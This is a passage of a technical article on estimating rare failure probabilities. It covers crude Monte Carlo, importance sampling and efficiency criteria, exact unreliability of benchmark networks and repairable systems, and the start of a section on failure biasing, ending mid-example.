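# Repairable systems and network unreliability as test problems for estimating rare failures

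## Why small failure probabilities are hard to estimate, and how estimators are judged

Reliability engineering studies how often systems built from fallible parts stop working. Much of this work involves finding a failure probability, such as the chance that a computer with a spare processor loses both processors before a technician replaces the first, or that a telephone network loses every route between two cities. For critical systems this probability is often tiny. *An Introduction to Monte Carlo Methods and Rare Event Simulation* (Rubino and Tuffin, 2009) mentions values between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁰, and lower ones. A realistic model usually has too many states for direct calculation, so engineers simulate it by running it many times with random faults and recording what happens. Rare-event simulation is a set of methods for doing this when an ordinary run almost never ends in failure.

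Repairable systems are one of two families of problems that have served as test cases for decades. A repairable system consists of components that break down at random and are then repaired. The usual model is a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one, with failure rates far below the repair rates. The goal is typically to estimate the probability that the system, starting with every component working, fails before it returns to that state.

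The second family, network unreliability, does not involve time. A network is a set of nodes joined by edges, and each edge is down with some small probability, independently of the rest. The two-terminal unreliability is the probability that no path of working edges joins two given nodes. *Techniques for Fast Simulation of Models of Highly Dependable Systems* (Nicola, Shahabuddin and Nakayama, 2001) calls systems like these static, in contrast to dynamic systems, which change over time.

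Researchers can compute exact failure probabilities for small repairable systems and small network unreliability problems, so they can use these problems to measure the error of a new method for estimating rare failures. This includes methods meant for neural networks with discrete inputs, though what a good result implies for neural networks depends on how closely those problems resemble the test problems.

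### Counting failures

The obvious method is crude Monte Carlo, which simulates the system as it is, n times independently. Each run gives a value Y, equal to 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The average of the n values is the estimate of the true failure probability, π (not the circle constant).

Its error follows from two lines of algebra. Y has mean π, and because Y² = Y, the mean of Y² is also π. The variance of one run is therefore π − π² = π(1−π), and averaging n independent runs divides it by n. What matters for a tiny probability is the error in proportion to the truth, since an error of 0.0001 is excellent when π is 0.3 and useless when π is 10⁻⁹. Dividing the standard deviation of the average by π gives

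√(π(1−π)/n) / π = √((1−π)/(nπ)).

The relative error of the estimator is the standard deviation of one run divided by the true failure probability π. For small π it is close to 1/√π, so it grows without limit as failures become rarer.

The relative error of the average falls to 10% when n = 100(1−π)/π. *Fast Simulation of Rare Events in Queueing and Reliability Models* (Heidelberger, 1993) uses a stricter standard, a 99% confidence interval that extends no more than 10% of the estimate to either side. This multiplies the required n by 2.576², or about 6.64.

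| True probability π | Runs for a relative error of 10% | Runs for ±10% at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 99,900 | 6.63 × 10⁵ |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 10⁸ | 6.64 × 10⁸ |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 10¹¹ | 6.64 × 10¹¹ |

At a million runs per second, the runs in the bottom right entry take nearly eight days. Tightening ±10% to ±1% takes 100 times as many runs, or more than two years.

If a simulation stops when n is far below 1/π, most experiments contain no failure. As Rubino and Tuffin point out, the estimate is then 0 and the usual confidence interval runs from 0 to 0. If a failure does occur, the estimate is much too high. For example, if π is 10⁻⁹, one failure in a million runs gives an estimate of 10⁻⁶, a thousand times the true value.

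### Sampling from a changed distribution

Importance sampling avoids this problem by simulating a different system in which failure is common, then correcting the estimate for the change. According to Heidelberger, physicists first used it on computers for nuclear calculations in the 1940s.

Consider the toss of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.001, where heads means failure. We can estimate this probability by tossing a fair coin instead. The fair coin lands heads 500 times as often, so we count each head as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 instead of 1, and each tail as 0. The average value of a toss is then ½ × 0.002 = 0.001, which is the probability we wanted. The weight 0.002 is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the outcome under the original distribution divided by its probability under the changed one.

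The same correction works for any model with discrete outcomes. Let p(x) be the original probability of outcome x, q(x) its changed probability, and h(x) = 1 if x is a failure and 0 if not. Then

π = Σ h(x) p(x) = Σ h(x) [p(x)/q(x)] q(x).

The sum on the right is the average of h(x) times the likelihood ratio when x is drawn from q. So the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it averages out to π over many repetitions of the whole experiment. This holds for any q that gives positive probability to every failure possible under p.

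The variance does depend on q, the probability that the substitute coin lands heads. For one toss, the estimator equals π/q with probability q and 0 otherwise, so its second moment is π²/q and its squared relative error is 1/q − 1. For a fair coin this is 1, so a hundred tosses give a relative error of 10%. The original coin would need 99,900 tosses to achieve the same error. Because the formula doesn't depend on π, a hundred tosses of the fair coin are also enough when the original coin lands heads only once in a billion tosses.

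The method is useful when there are many coins. A single coin needs no simulation because the weight already contains π. The likelihood ratio is a product with one factor per component for independent components, and one factor per step for a Markov chain. The engineer knows every factor but not the total probability of all the combinations that bring the system down.

Setting q = 1 for the single coin makes every toss a head with weight π, so one toss returns the exact answer. This generalizes to the zero-variance distribution, which is the original distribution conditioned on failure. Sampling from it directly would require already knowing π, but a good q should resemble it. A bad q can be worse than leaving the distribution unchanged. Heidelberger gives the example of estimating the probability that an exponential lifetime exceeds some time t, where sampling lifetimes with at least double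 the true failure rate yields an estimator with infinite variance. That change makes the event rarer, but Nicola and colleagues warn that a change that makes failure more common can also raise the variance substantially if it favours the wrong failures.

### Behaviour as failures become rarer

A method that works well at π = 10⁻⁴ might perform badly at 10⁻⁸. To study this, theorists add a rarity parameter ε to the model and let it approach zero. In a repairable system, component i might fail at rate aᵢε^bᵢ, with aᵢ and bᵢ positive constants, while repair rates stay fixed. In a network, ε scales the probability that an edge is broken. The true probability π(ε), the output of one run Y(ε) and its standard deviation σ(ε) then depend on ε. *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation* (L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues, 2010) collects the field's criteria for judging estimators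 in this limit.

An estimator has bounded relative error if

lim sup σ(ε)/π(ε) < ∞ as ε → 0.

A bound on the relative error limits the number of runs needed. If the relative error never exceeds 10, then by Heidelberger's calculation 6.64 × 10⁴ runs are enough to meet his ±10% standard, however rare the failure.

Logarithmic efficiency is weaker. It requires that

lim ln E[Y²(ε)] / ln π(ε) = 2 as ε → 0.

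The ratio cannot exceed 2, because a variance is never negative and so E[Y²] is at least π². The relative error of an estimator that attains 2 may still grow, but more slowly than any power of 1/π. In queueing and finance this is often the best that known methods achieve, and *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) notes that even this slow growth is not easy to achieve in practice.

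Vanishing relative error is the strongest of the three:

lim σ(ε)/π(ε) = 0 as ε → 0.

With a fixed number of runs, the estimate then becomes more accurate as the failure becomes rarer. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (2026), researchers often regard this property as the highest notion of efficiency. L'Ecuyer and colleagues proved that an estimator can have it only if its sampling distribution approaches the zero-variance distribution as ε shrinks.

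The coin is enough to separate all of these. Let heads have true probability ε, and let the substitute coin's probability of heads, q, depend on ε in different ways:

| Choice of q | Squared relative error | Runs for 10% at ε = 10⁻⁶ | Limit of ln E[Y²] / ln π | Strongest property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε (crude Monte Carlo) | 1/ε − 1 | about 10⁸ | 1 | none |
| √ε | 1/√ε − 1 | 99,900 | 1.5 | none |
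| 1/ln(1/ε) | ln(1/ε) − 1 | 1,282 | 2 | logarithmic efficiency |
| ½ | 1 | 100 | 2 | bounded relative error |
| 1 − ε | ε/(1−ε) | 1 | 2 | vanishing relative error |

The method in the second row has none of the three properties, yet it improves on crude Monte Carlo by a factor of a thousand. The criteria describe how an estimator behaves as ε shrinks, so a method that fails them can still be adequate at the value of ε that a user needs.

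The third row, where an estimator is logarithmically efficient but has unbounded relative error, depends on a logarithm. This case cannot occur when π and the second moment both behave like powers of ε. Suppose π shrinks like ε². If the second moment shrinks like ε³, the ratio of logarithms tends to 3/2 and the relative error is unbounded. For the ratio to reach 2, the second moment must shrink like ε⁴, and then the relative error is bounded. L'Ecuyer and colleagues showed that both quantities behave like powers of ε in repairable systems under the commonly used importance-sampling schemes, so logarithmic efficiency and bounded relative error are equivalent there.

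A bound on relative error can also be too high to be useful. It means only that the required effort eventually stops growing as failures become rarer. Nicola and colleagues caution that for systems with a lot of redundancy, at realistic failure rates, a method with bounded relative error may not even beat crude Monte Carlo.

### Counting the cost

None of these definitions accounts for computing time, and Blanchet, Glynn and colleagues (2007) describe a way to exploit this in an earlier abstract of the same title. In crude Monte Carlo with π = ε, one run has a squared relative error of about 1/ε. If a "run" is redefined as the average of ⌈1/ε⌉ ordinary runs, its squared relative error is about 1 for every ε, so the estimator satisfies the definition of bounded relative error. But the estimator is no more efficient, because each new run requires many ordinary ones, a billion of them at ε =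 10⁻⁹.

The remedy is to multiply the variance by the expected computing time t(ε) of one run. The product is the work-normalized variance, and dividing it by π² puts it on a relative scale:

t(ε) σ²(ε) / π²(ε).

Averaging k runs divides the variance by k and multiplies the time by k, so their product does not change. In the example, if one ordinary run takes time c, the crude estimator has a squared relative error of about 1/ε, and multiplying this by the time gives about c/ε. The repackaged estimator takes time c/ε and has a squared relative error of 1, which gives the same product.

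When computing time is counted, a method that cuts the variance by a factor of 1,000 but takes 20 times as long per run is 50 times more efficient. Nicola and colleagues therefore consider the ratio of total effort a fairer measure than the ratio of variances. Accounting for time can also show that an estimator is better than its variance suggests. Blanchet and colleagues cite one whose second moment, relative to π², grows like 1/ε while its time per run falls like ε, so the product stays bounded.

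Expected time is still a crude measure, because if a few runs take far longer than the rest, it can seem acceptable while the chance of finishing even one run within a fixed budget goes to zero. L'Ecuyer and colleagues raise this objection but do not resolve it.

### What a known answer adds

All these criteria depend on the true σ, which is unknown in practice. Analysts instead use the sample variance, which they compute from the same runs as the estimate. If those runs missed some of the ways the system fails, the sample variance does not reflect them either.

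Suppose a system can fail in two mutually exclusive ways, A and B, each with probability 10⁻⁶, so that π = 2 × 10⁻⁶. An engineer who overlooks B samples from a distribution that raises the probability of A to ½ and leaves that of B at 10⁻⁶. The estimator is unbiased because B keeps a positive probability, but there is a 99% chance that B never occurs in 10,000 runs. If it doesn't, about 5,000 runs give 2 × 10⁻⁶ and the rest give zero, so the estimate is near 10⁻⁶, half the true value, with a computed relative error of 1%.

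The true relative error after 10,000 runs is about 500%. B occurs in one experiment in a hundred, and its likelihood ratio of 1 then raises the estimate to about 10⁻⁴, fifty times too high. These rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates, so an unbiased method can be wrong nearly every time it is used. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves that the same thing happens when failure can occur in either tail of a normal variable, and it has also happened in published simulations of repairable systems.

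An estimator with bounded relative error can still have an unreliable sample variance, because bounded relative error limits only the second moment of Y, and a reliable variance estimate needs control of a higher moment. L'Ecuyer and colleagues observe that the relative variance is often harder to estimate than the mean. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) analyzes the rule of stopping once the estimated variance falls below some tolerance. With high probability, the rule stops at or before a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, regardless of the two distributions and of how many samples the problem needs, so a small estimated variance, though necessary for convergence, is not sufficient.

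One way to judge an estimator is to require a guarantee that holds at finite sample sizes. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) does this, and accepts neither a point estimate nor an asymptotic confidence interval without such a guarantee. The other way is to test the estimator on problems whose answer can be obtained independently of the simulation. Enumerating every state gives the answer without sampling error, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of components. A network of 20 edges has about a million states, and one of 60 edges has about 10¹⁸.

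On the small network, an experimenter can run an estimator a thousand times and count how many of its confidence intervals contain π. The experimenter can also compute the exact variance of the importance-sampling estimator from its second moment, which is the sum of p(x)²/q(x) over all failures. In the example above, this sum would reveal the problem because B contributes 10⁻⁶ to it, half a million times as much as A.

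## The two problem families and their exact answers, 1956 to the 1980s

The mathematical study of network reliability began with relays, the electrically operated switches of telephone exchanges and early computers. A poor relay sometimes stays open when it should close, or closes when it should stay open. Edward Moore and Claude Shannon showed in *Reliable Circuits Using Less Reliable Relays* (1956) that a designer can make a switch as reliable as required by replacing one poor relay with a network of equally poor ones. Tanguy's *Exact solutions for the two- and all-terminal reliabilities of a simple ladder* dates the literature on network reliability from their work. A network of relays conducts when a path of closed contacts joins its two ends, so the probability that it fails to conduct is a two-terminal unreliability, with the contacts as edges.

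### The structure function

To calculate such a probability, an engineer needs a rule that uses the states of the components to determine whether the system works. Let xᵢ be 1 if component i works and 0 if it is down. The structure function φ(x₁, …, xₘ) equals 1 if the system works with its components in those states and 0 if it has failed. The failure probability is the total probability of all combinations of component states for which φ = 0.

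In the standard models of both families, φ is monotone, meaning that repairing a component never breaks a working system. This lets us describe φ by its minimal cuts, which is much shorter than listing all 2ᵐ states. A minimal cut is a set of edges whose joint failure is enough to disconnect the terminals, but would not be enough if any one edge were left out. The network is down exactly when every edge of at least one minimal cut is down, so the minimal cuts determine φ. The same holds for a repairable system, with components in place of edges. For example, in a computer with one spare processor, the two processors form a minimal cut.

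### The bridge network, worked in full

The smallest network that shows why the problem is hard has four nodes and five edges. The terminals are s and t, and the other nodes are a and b. Edges sa and at form one route between the terminals, edges sb and bt form another, and edge ab bridges the two. Each edge is down with probability q, independently of the others, and nodes never fail.

Five edges have 2⁵ = 32 states, few enough to check by hand:

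| Edges down | Number of states | States with s and t disconnected | Probability of each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | (1−q)⁵ |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | q(1−q)⁴ |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | q²(1−q)³ |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | q³(1−q)² |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | q⁴(1−q) |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | q⁵ |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives the unreliability:

2q²(1−q)³ + 8q³(1−q)² + 5q⁴(1−q) + q⁵ = 2q² + 2q³ − 5q⁴ + 2q⁵.

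At q = 0.01 this polynomial equals 2.019502 × 10⁻⁴. Tanguy's general formula for ladder-shaped networks gives the same polynomial when the ladder is the size of the bridge.

The minimal cuts lead to the same answer without a list of states. There are four of them: {sa, sb}, {at, bt}, {sa, ab, bt} and {sb, ab, at}. Their probabilities add up to 2q² + 2q³, but this sum counts some states more than once. If sa, sb, at and bt are all down, for instance, then both two-edge cuts have failed. Inclusion–exclusion corrects for this by subtracting the probability that two given cuts fail together, for every pair, then adding back the triples, and so on:

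- The four single cuts contribute 2q² + 2q³.
- Of the six pairs, five cover four edges and one covers all five, so we subtract 5q⁴ + q⁵.
- Each of the four triples covers all five edges, so we add 4q⁵.
- All four cuts together cover all five edges, so we subtract q⁵.

The total is again 2q² + 2q³ − 5q⁴ + 2q⁵. At q = 0.01, stopping after the single cuts gives an upper bound of 2.02 × 10⁻⁴, and stopping after the pairs gives a lower bound of 2.019499 × 10⁻⁴. These bounds can be very tight for rare failures. But the full calculation scales poorly because c minimal cuts produce 2ᶜ − 1 terms, which is 15 terms for four cuts and about a trillion for 40.

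The leading term, 2q², comes from the two cuts that have only two edges. It is 7% below the exact value at q = 0.1, 1% below at q = 0.01, where it equals 2 × 10⁻⁴, and 0.1% below at q = 0.001. In general, if every edge fails with probability q and the smallest cuts have k edges each, the unreliability approaches the number of such cuts times qᵏ as q shrinks. If the edges have different failure probabilities, a larger cut can be more likely to fail than a smaller one. For example, if sa, ab and bt each fail with probability 0.1, and sb and at with probability 0.0001, the three-edge cut {sa, ab, bt} has probability 10⁻³, a hundred times that of either two-edge cut.

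The bridge also reduces both kinds of relay error, as Moore and Shannon wanted. Its minimal paths, the sets of edges that connect s to t with no unneeded edge, are {sa, at}, {sb, bt}, {sa, ab, bt} and {sb, ab, at}. They have the same sizes and overlap in the same way as the cuts, so the same polynomial in the relays' error probability gives the chance that the bridge closes when it should be open and the chance that it stays open when it should be closed. If each of the five relays makes each kind of error 1% of the time, the bridge makes each kind about 0.02% of the time.

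### Factoring and decision diagrams

Factoring is a way to avoid both the list of states and the sum over cuts. Pick an edge e that is down with probability qₑ. If e works, its two end nodes are effectively one node, so we merge them. If e is down, we delete it. In both cases the network that remains has one edge fewer, and

U(G) = (1 − qₑ) U(G with e merged) + qₑ U(G with e deleted),

where U is the unreliability. Tanguy, in *What is the probability of connecting two points?*, gives a version with a third term for nodes that can also fail.

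The best choice for the bridge is the edge ab. If ab works, a and b merge, and the network becomes a pair of parallel edges followed by another pair. Each pair fails with probability q², so the network fails with probability 1 − (1−q²)² = 2q² − q⁴. If ab fails, two separate routes of two edges each remain. A route fails with probability 2q − q², and both fail with probability (2q − q²)² = 4q² − 4q³ + q⁴. Weighting the two results by 1 − q and q and adding them gives the same polynomial as before.

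This took two small calculations instead of listing 32 states because the remaining networks were series-parallel. Two edges in series act as one edge that works with probability p₁p₂, and two in parallel act as one that works with probability p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂. Without these simplifications, factoring on every edge reproduces the full list of states. The number of subproblems also depends on the order in which edges are factored. In *Network Reliability and the Factoring Theorem* (1983), A. Satyanarayana and Mark Chang worked out how to choose edges to minimize that number.

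Factoring can still solve the same subproblem many times over. A binary decision diagram avoids this by storing each distinct subproblem once. Every point in the diagram asks whether one particular edge works, and two arrows lead from it to whatever remains to be decided. In the bridge, suppose we ask about the edges in the order sa, sb, ab, at, bt. A complete tree of questions has 31 points, but eight are enough:

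| Question | What is known so far | Chance that the network fails, at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Does sa work? | nothing | 2.019502 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Does sb work? | sa works | 1.0099 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Does sb work? | sa is down | 1.019701 × 10⁻² |
| Does ab work? | s reaches only a | 1.99 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Does ab work? | s reaches only b | 1.99 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Does at work? | s reaches both a and b | 10⁻⁴ |
| Does at work? | s reaches only a, and ab is down | 10⁻² |
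| Does bt work? | only bt can still complete a path | 10⁻² |

A computer fills in the last column from the bottom up. For example, the entry for the case where s reaches only a is a weighted average over the two states of edge ab. The edge works with probability 0.99, which leaves a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, and is down with probability 0.01, which leaves 10⁻². The average is 1.99 × 10⁻⁴.

The reduction in computation is enormous for a long, narrow network, because each stage depends only on which nodes s can reach among the few at the current position. Tanguy's ladder paper cites decision-diagram calculations by Kuo and collaborators for a ladder of 2 × 100 nodes, which has 298 edges and therefore about 5 × 10⁸⁹ states.

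A complete diagram also lets an experimenter sample directly from the zero-variance distribution. At q = 0.01, the probability that sa is down given that the bridge has failed is 0.01 × 0.01019701 / 0.0002019502, or about 50.5%. The remaining rows give the conditional probabilities for the other edges in the same way. An experimenter can use these probabilities to check how close an importance-sampling distribution is to the zero-variance one.

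### Linear equations for repairable systems

For a repairable system, the quantity to calculate is the probability of failure within one regeneration cycle, the time between consecutive visits to the state in which every component works. Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues explain in *Path-ZVA* (2018) that this probability is enough to calculate many other measures, such as the mean time to failure, without estimating another rare event.

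The time the system spends in each state has no effect on whether it reaches failure before full repair, so we can replace the continuous-time process with its sequence of jumps. The probability of jumping from state x to state z, p(x, z), is the rate of that transition divided by the total rate of leaving x.

Let u(x) be the probability that the system, now in state x, fails before every component works again. A failed state has u = 1, and a return to the fully working state ends the cycle with u = 0. For every other state,

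u(x) = Σ p(x, z) u(z),

where the sum runs over all states z that the system can jump to from x. This gives one linear equation for each unknown. The answer, π, is the average of u over the first jump out of the fully working state.

Take two components, A and B, and suppose the system is down when both are down. A fails at a rate of 0.001 per hour and B at 0.002 per hour, and a repair takes an hour on average, so its rate is 1. The first failure is A's with probability 0.001/0.003 = 1/3 and B's with probability 2/3. If A is down, B either fails before the repair is complete or it doesn't:

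u(A down) = 0.002/(0.002 + 1) = 0.001996.

Similarly, u(B down) = 0.001/(0.001 + 1) = 0.000999. Therefore

π = ⅓ × 0.001996 + ⅔ × 0.000999 = 0.001331.

About one cycle in 751 ends in failure. Each cycle lasts about 334 hours on average, nearly all of it before the first breakdown. The mean time to failure is 334.3/0.001331, or about 251,000 hours (nearly 29 years).

These two equations were easy to solve because neither unknown appeared in the other's equation. That changes with a third component. Suppose one machine is running and two identical spares stand idle. The running machine fails at rate ε, idle machines don't fail, and a technician repairs one machine at a time at rate 1. While a machine is under repair, the next event is a failure with probability f = ε/(1+ε) and a completed repair with probability r = 1/(1+ε). Let u₁ and u₂ be the probabilities of system failure with one and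 two machines down. Then

u₁ = f u₂ and u₂ = f + r u₁.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives u₁ = f²/(1 − fr) = ε²/(1 + ε + ε²). The cycle always begins with one machine breaking down, so this is also π. For n machines the same method gives

π = εⁿ⁻¹/(1 + ε + … + εⁿ⁻¹).

With ten machines and ε = 0.1, π is 9.0 × 10⁻¹⁰. This simple model gives an exact answer for a highly redundant system in which individual failures are not especially rare.

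Larger models need a computer. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for linear equations, takes a number of steps proportional to the cube of the number of states. Iterative methods such as Gauss–Seidel need much less computation when each state has few successors. They start from a guess and recompute each u(x) from the values at x's successors until the values stop changing. The result has no sampling error but has a small numerical error that depends on when the iteration stops, so the "exact" answers for large repairable systems are less exact than a polynomial such as the one for the bridge.

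### Two standard instances

A common benchmark network is the dodecahedron, the solid with twelve pentagonal faces. Its 20 corners are the nodes and its 30 edges are the links, with the terminals at opposite corners. *Reliability Estimation for Networks with Minimal Flow Demand and Random Link* (2018) calls it a standard benchmark and uses a variant with random link capacities. In the ordinary version, each link either works or doesn't, so the network has 2³⁰ states, a little over a billion. A computer that checks a million states per second can check them all in about 18 minutes.

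The small cuts of the dodecahedron are easy to count. Each node has three edges, so the smallest cuts are the three edges at s and the three edges at t. To find the next smallest, put a terminal together with one of its neighbours and cut the four edges that leave the pair. Each terminal has three neighbours, which makes six such cuts. There are also 24 minimal cuts with five edges. Of these, 18 surround a terminal and two other nodes in a chain, and six surround a pentagon that contains a terminal. Six overlaps between three-edge and four-edge cuts also cover five edges, so inclusion–exclusion reduces the coefficient of q⁵ from 24 to 18. The unreliability therefore begins

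2q³ + 6q⁴ + 18q⁵ + …

At q = 0.01 this is about 2.062 × 10⁻⁶, and at q = 0.001 it is about 2.006 × 10⁻⁹. The two smallest cuts account for 97% of the first value and 99.7% of the second.

The corresponding benchmark for repairable systems is the distributed database system, which Reijsbergen and colleagues trace to the 1970s. Their version has a pair of processors, two pairs of disk controllers, and six clusters of six disks each. The system is down if both processors, both controllers in a pair, or four disks in the same cluster are down. A state records how many components are down in each of the three pairs (0, 1 or 2) and each of the six clusters (0 to 4), so there are 3³ × 5⁶ = 421,875 states.

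The number of states depends on the repair rule as well as the components. If a single technician repairs components in the order they failed, the state must include that order, and k components can fail in k! orders. Reijsbergen and colleagues put the total for this rule at 2,123,047,371 states. Storing one eight-byte number per state takes 3.4 megabytes for the smaller model and 17 gigabytes for the larger one, not counting transitions.

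For the three repair rules that need only the counts, they calculated failure probabilities with PRISM, a program that analyzes probabilistic models numerically. The calculation typically took less than a second. In this version, each processor or controller fails at rate ε²/2 and each disk at rate ε²/6. Processors and controllers are repaired at rate 1, and disks at the much slower rate ε.

| Repair rule | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.003 |
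|---|---|---|---|---|
| A technician for each type | 3.441 × 10⁻³ | 1.859 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.790 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.532 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One technician, disks first | 4.925 × 10⁻² | 1.704 × 10⁻³ | 1.367 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.101 × 10⁻⁵ |
| One technician, processors first | 8.419 × 10⁻³ | 1.954 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.798 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.533 × 10⁻⁶ |

A hand calculation confirms the scale of these numbers. The processors and controllers together fail at rate 3ε² and the disks at 6ε², so the first failure is a processor or controller with probability 1/3. Its twin then fails before the repair finishes with probability about ε²/2. The product, ε²/6, is 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ at ε = 0.003, close to the values in the first and third rows.

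Under the disks-first rule, failure is about seven times as likely at ε = 0.003. A disk breaks first with probability 2/3 and then occupies the technician for an average time of 1/ε. During this time, a processor or controller fails with probability about 3ε, and its twin also fails with probability about ε/2 while the first one waits for repair. This adds ⅔ × 3ε × ε/2 = ε² to the original ε²/6.

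Reijsbergen and colleagues give no PRISM value for the rule that repairs follow the order of failure. Their estimates for that rule come from simulation, so a test using it cannot measure the error against an independent answer.

### Why exact answers stop at small or special networks

In 1979 Leslie Valiant proved in *The Complexity of Enumeration and Reliability Problems* that two-terminal reliability is #P-complete, which is a reason to think that no algorithm would remove this limit. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains problems that ask how many solutions exist, when a computer can quickly check whether any proposed solution is valid. A problem in #P is #P-complete if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every other problem in the class. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.

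If every edge works with probability ½, all 2ᵐ states are equally likely, and the network's reliability is the number of connected states divided by 2ᵐ. For the bridge it is 16/32. An exact method for computing reliability can therefore also count the connected states. A fast method for this would also solve the NP-complete problems, which ask whether a solution exists, because a count answers that question too. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

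J. Scott Provan and Michael Ball extended the result in *The Complexity of Counting Cuts and of Computing the Probability That a Graph Is Connected* (1983). They proved that it is #P-complete to compute the probability that all nodes of a network can reach one another, and also to count the smallest cuts between two terminals. The second result matters for rare failures because the coefficient in an approximation such as 2q² is the number of smallest cuts. Fast algorithms can find the exponent, which is the size of those cuts, but counting them in a general network is as hard as any problem in #P.

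According to Tanguy, the two-terminal problem remains #P-hard (at least as hard as everything in #P) for networks drawn on a plane without crossings, with perfect nodes and identical edges. These results concern the worst case, however, and networks with a special shape can still have fast methods. One example is Tanguy's ladder, which has two parallel rows of nodes with rungs between them. Each added cell requires one more multiplication by a 3 × 3 matrix, so a spreadsheet can compute the reliability of a ladder of any length. If each edge works with probability 0.9 and nodes are perfect, his formula gives a probability of about 0.304 that opposite corners of the 2 × 100 ladder are connected.

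The method becomes harder to apply as the network gets wider. Adding diagonals to the two-row ladder enlarges the matrix to 5 × 5. For a strip three nodes wide, Tanguy needed a 13 × 13 matrix.

The leading term can also be a poor approximation for long ladders. A ladder with n cells has n + 2 two-edge cuts between opposite corners, so the leading term of its unreliability is (n + 2)q². For the 2 × 100 ladder (n = 99) at q = 0.1, this gives 1.01, which is impossible for a probability, while the true unreliability is about 0.70. Tanguy's rule of thumb is to use the expansion only when nq is small.

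Exact answers for special families also help judge approximations that come without an error estimate. In *Exact solutions for the two- and all-terminal reliabilities of the Brecht-Colbourn ladder*, Tanguy solved a ladder of 25 nodes and 47 edges and compared the result with three published lower bounds. When each edge works with probability 0.99, the exact reliability is 0.999778, and the best bound gives 0.999524. The corresponding unreliabilities, 2.22 × 10⁻⁴ and 4.76 × 10⁻⁴, differ by a factor of more than two, although the reliabilities are nearly equal. The weakest bound, 0.961964, overstates the unreliability by a factor of 171.

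Exact calculation can also be feasible for sparse networks without such a regular shape. *A C++ class for algebraic reliability computations* (2021) reports exact results for GARR, the Italian research and education network, which at the time had 41 nodes and 52 connections. Checking its 2⁵² edge states at a million per second would take over 140 years. The calculation instead uses the network's minimal paths, and in the paper's tests on random networks, the running time depended heavily on the number of minimal paths.

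### An error in a published reference value

Mistakes in carrying out an exact method can still produce a wrong number. Luigi Fratta and Ugo Montanari's 1978 paper *A Recursive Method Based on Case Analysis for Computing Network Reliability* gives a two-terminal reliability of 0.9304662 for one of its example networks. Tanguy corrects this to 187584521003/200000000000, or about 0.9379226, in a note in the reference list of his first ladder paper.

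The reliabilities differ by less than 1%, but the printed one implies an unreliability of 0.0695, which is 12% above the correct value of 0.0621. If a researcher had tested a sound estimator with a relative error of 1% on this network, the result would have been about twelve standard errors from the printed value, and the researcher might well have blamed the estimator.

In this case failure is common enough for crude Monte Carlo to rule out the printed value, since its relative error falls to 1% after about 151,000 runs. For rare failures the same check would take far too long, so comparing against a second exact method is more practical. Tanguy checked his ladder formulas for small sizes with a separate technique that splits the ways of connecting the terminals into non-overlapping events. His results for the 2 × 20 and 2 × 100 ladders agree with earlier values from decision diagrams. In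 *Exact two-terminal reliability of some directed networks* (2008), Tanguy proposed extending this work into a catalogue of exactly solvable networks to serve as benchmarks.

Two correct calculations can also disagree if they are for slightly different networks. The GARR results in *A C++ class for algebraic reliability computations* differ from those in an earlier paper because the earlier version of the network had 42 nodes instead of 41, some different connections, and a different number of minimal paths.

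## Repairable systems and the first proof of bounded relative error, 1984 to 1994

Once a component fails in a highly reliable repairable system, the next event is almost always its repair. Nearly all the effort of crude simulation therefore goes into runs with one breakdown, one repair and no system failure. E. E. Lewis and F. Böhm addressed this in *Monte Carlo Simulation of Markov Unreliability Models* (1984) by making failures more likely relative to repairs and weighting each run by its likelihood ratio. This technique is called failure biasing. Heidelberger, Nicola and Shahabuddin credit Lewis and Böhm with starting work on fast simulation of Markovian reliability models.

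Failure biasing remained largely a heuristic for ten years, until Shahabuddin (1994) supplied a mathematical theory in *Importance Sampling for the Simulation of Highly Reliable Markovian Systems*. He proved that the original form of the method may not have bounded relative error for a large class of systems, and that a modified form has it in general.

### Simple and balanced failure biasing

Both forms change the jump probabilities p(x, z), where x is the system's present state and z is its next state. The analyst picks a biasing probability ρ, usually between 0.5 and 0.9. In every state where either a failure or a repair could come next, the failures get a total probability of ρ and the repairs get a total of 1 − ρ.

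The original form, simple failure biasing, keeps the proportions within each group. If f(x) is the original probability that the next event is a failure of any kind, the new jump probabilities are

q(x, z) = ρ p(x, z) / f(x) for a failure,

q(x, z) = (1 − ρ) p(x, z) / (1 − f(x)) for a repair.

States that allow only failures or only repairs keep their original probabilities. This includes the state in which every component works.

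Balanced failure biasing treats repairs in the same way but makes all failures equally likely. If m(x) different failures can come next in state x, then

q(x, z) = ρ / m(x) for a failure.

In the fully working state, where no repair is possible, each failure gets probability 1/m(x).

A run ends when the system fails or when every component works again. Its value is the product of p/q over all its jumps if the system fails, and zero otherwise. Suppose the next event is a failure with probability 0.001 and a repair with probability 0.999. With ρ = ½, a failure multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.002 and a repair by 1.998. With ρ = 0.99, a repair multiplies it by nearly 100. Nicola and colleagues warn that a ρ too close to 1 can increase the variance or even make it infinite.

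### A system with one rarely failing component

A small system is enough to show how the two forms differ. It has four components of type A, which each fail at rate ε, and one component B, which fails at the much lower rate ε². One repair unit repairs failed components at rate 1. The system is down if B and at least one A are down, or if all four A components are down.

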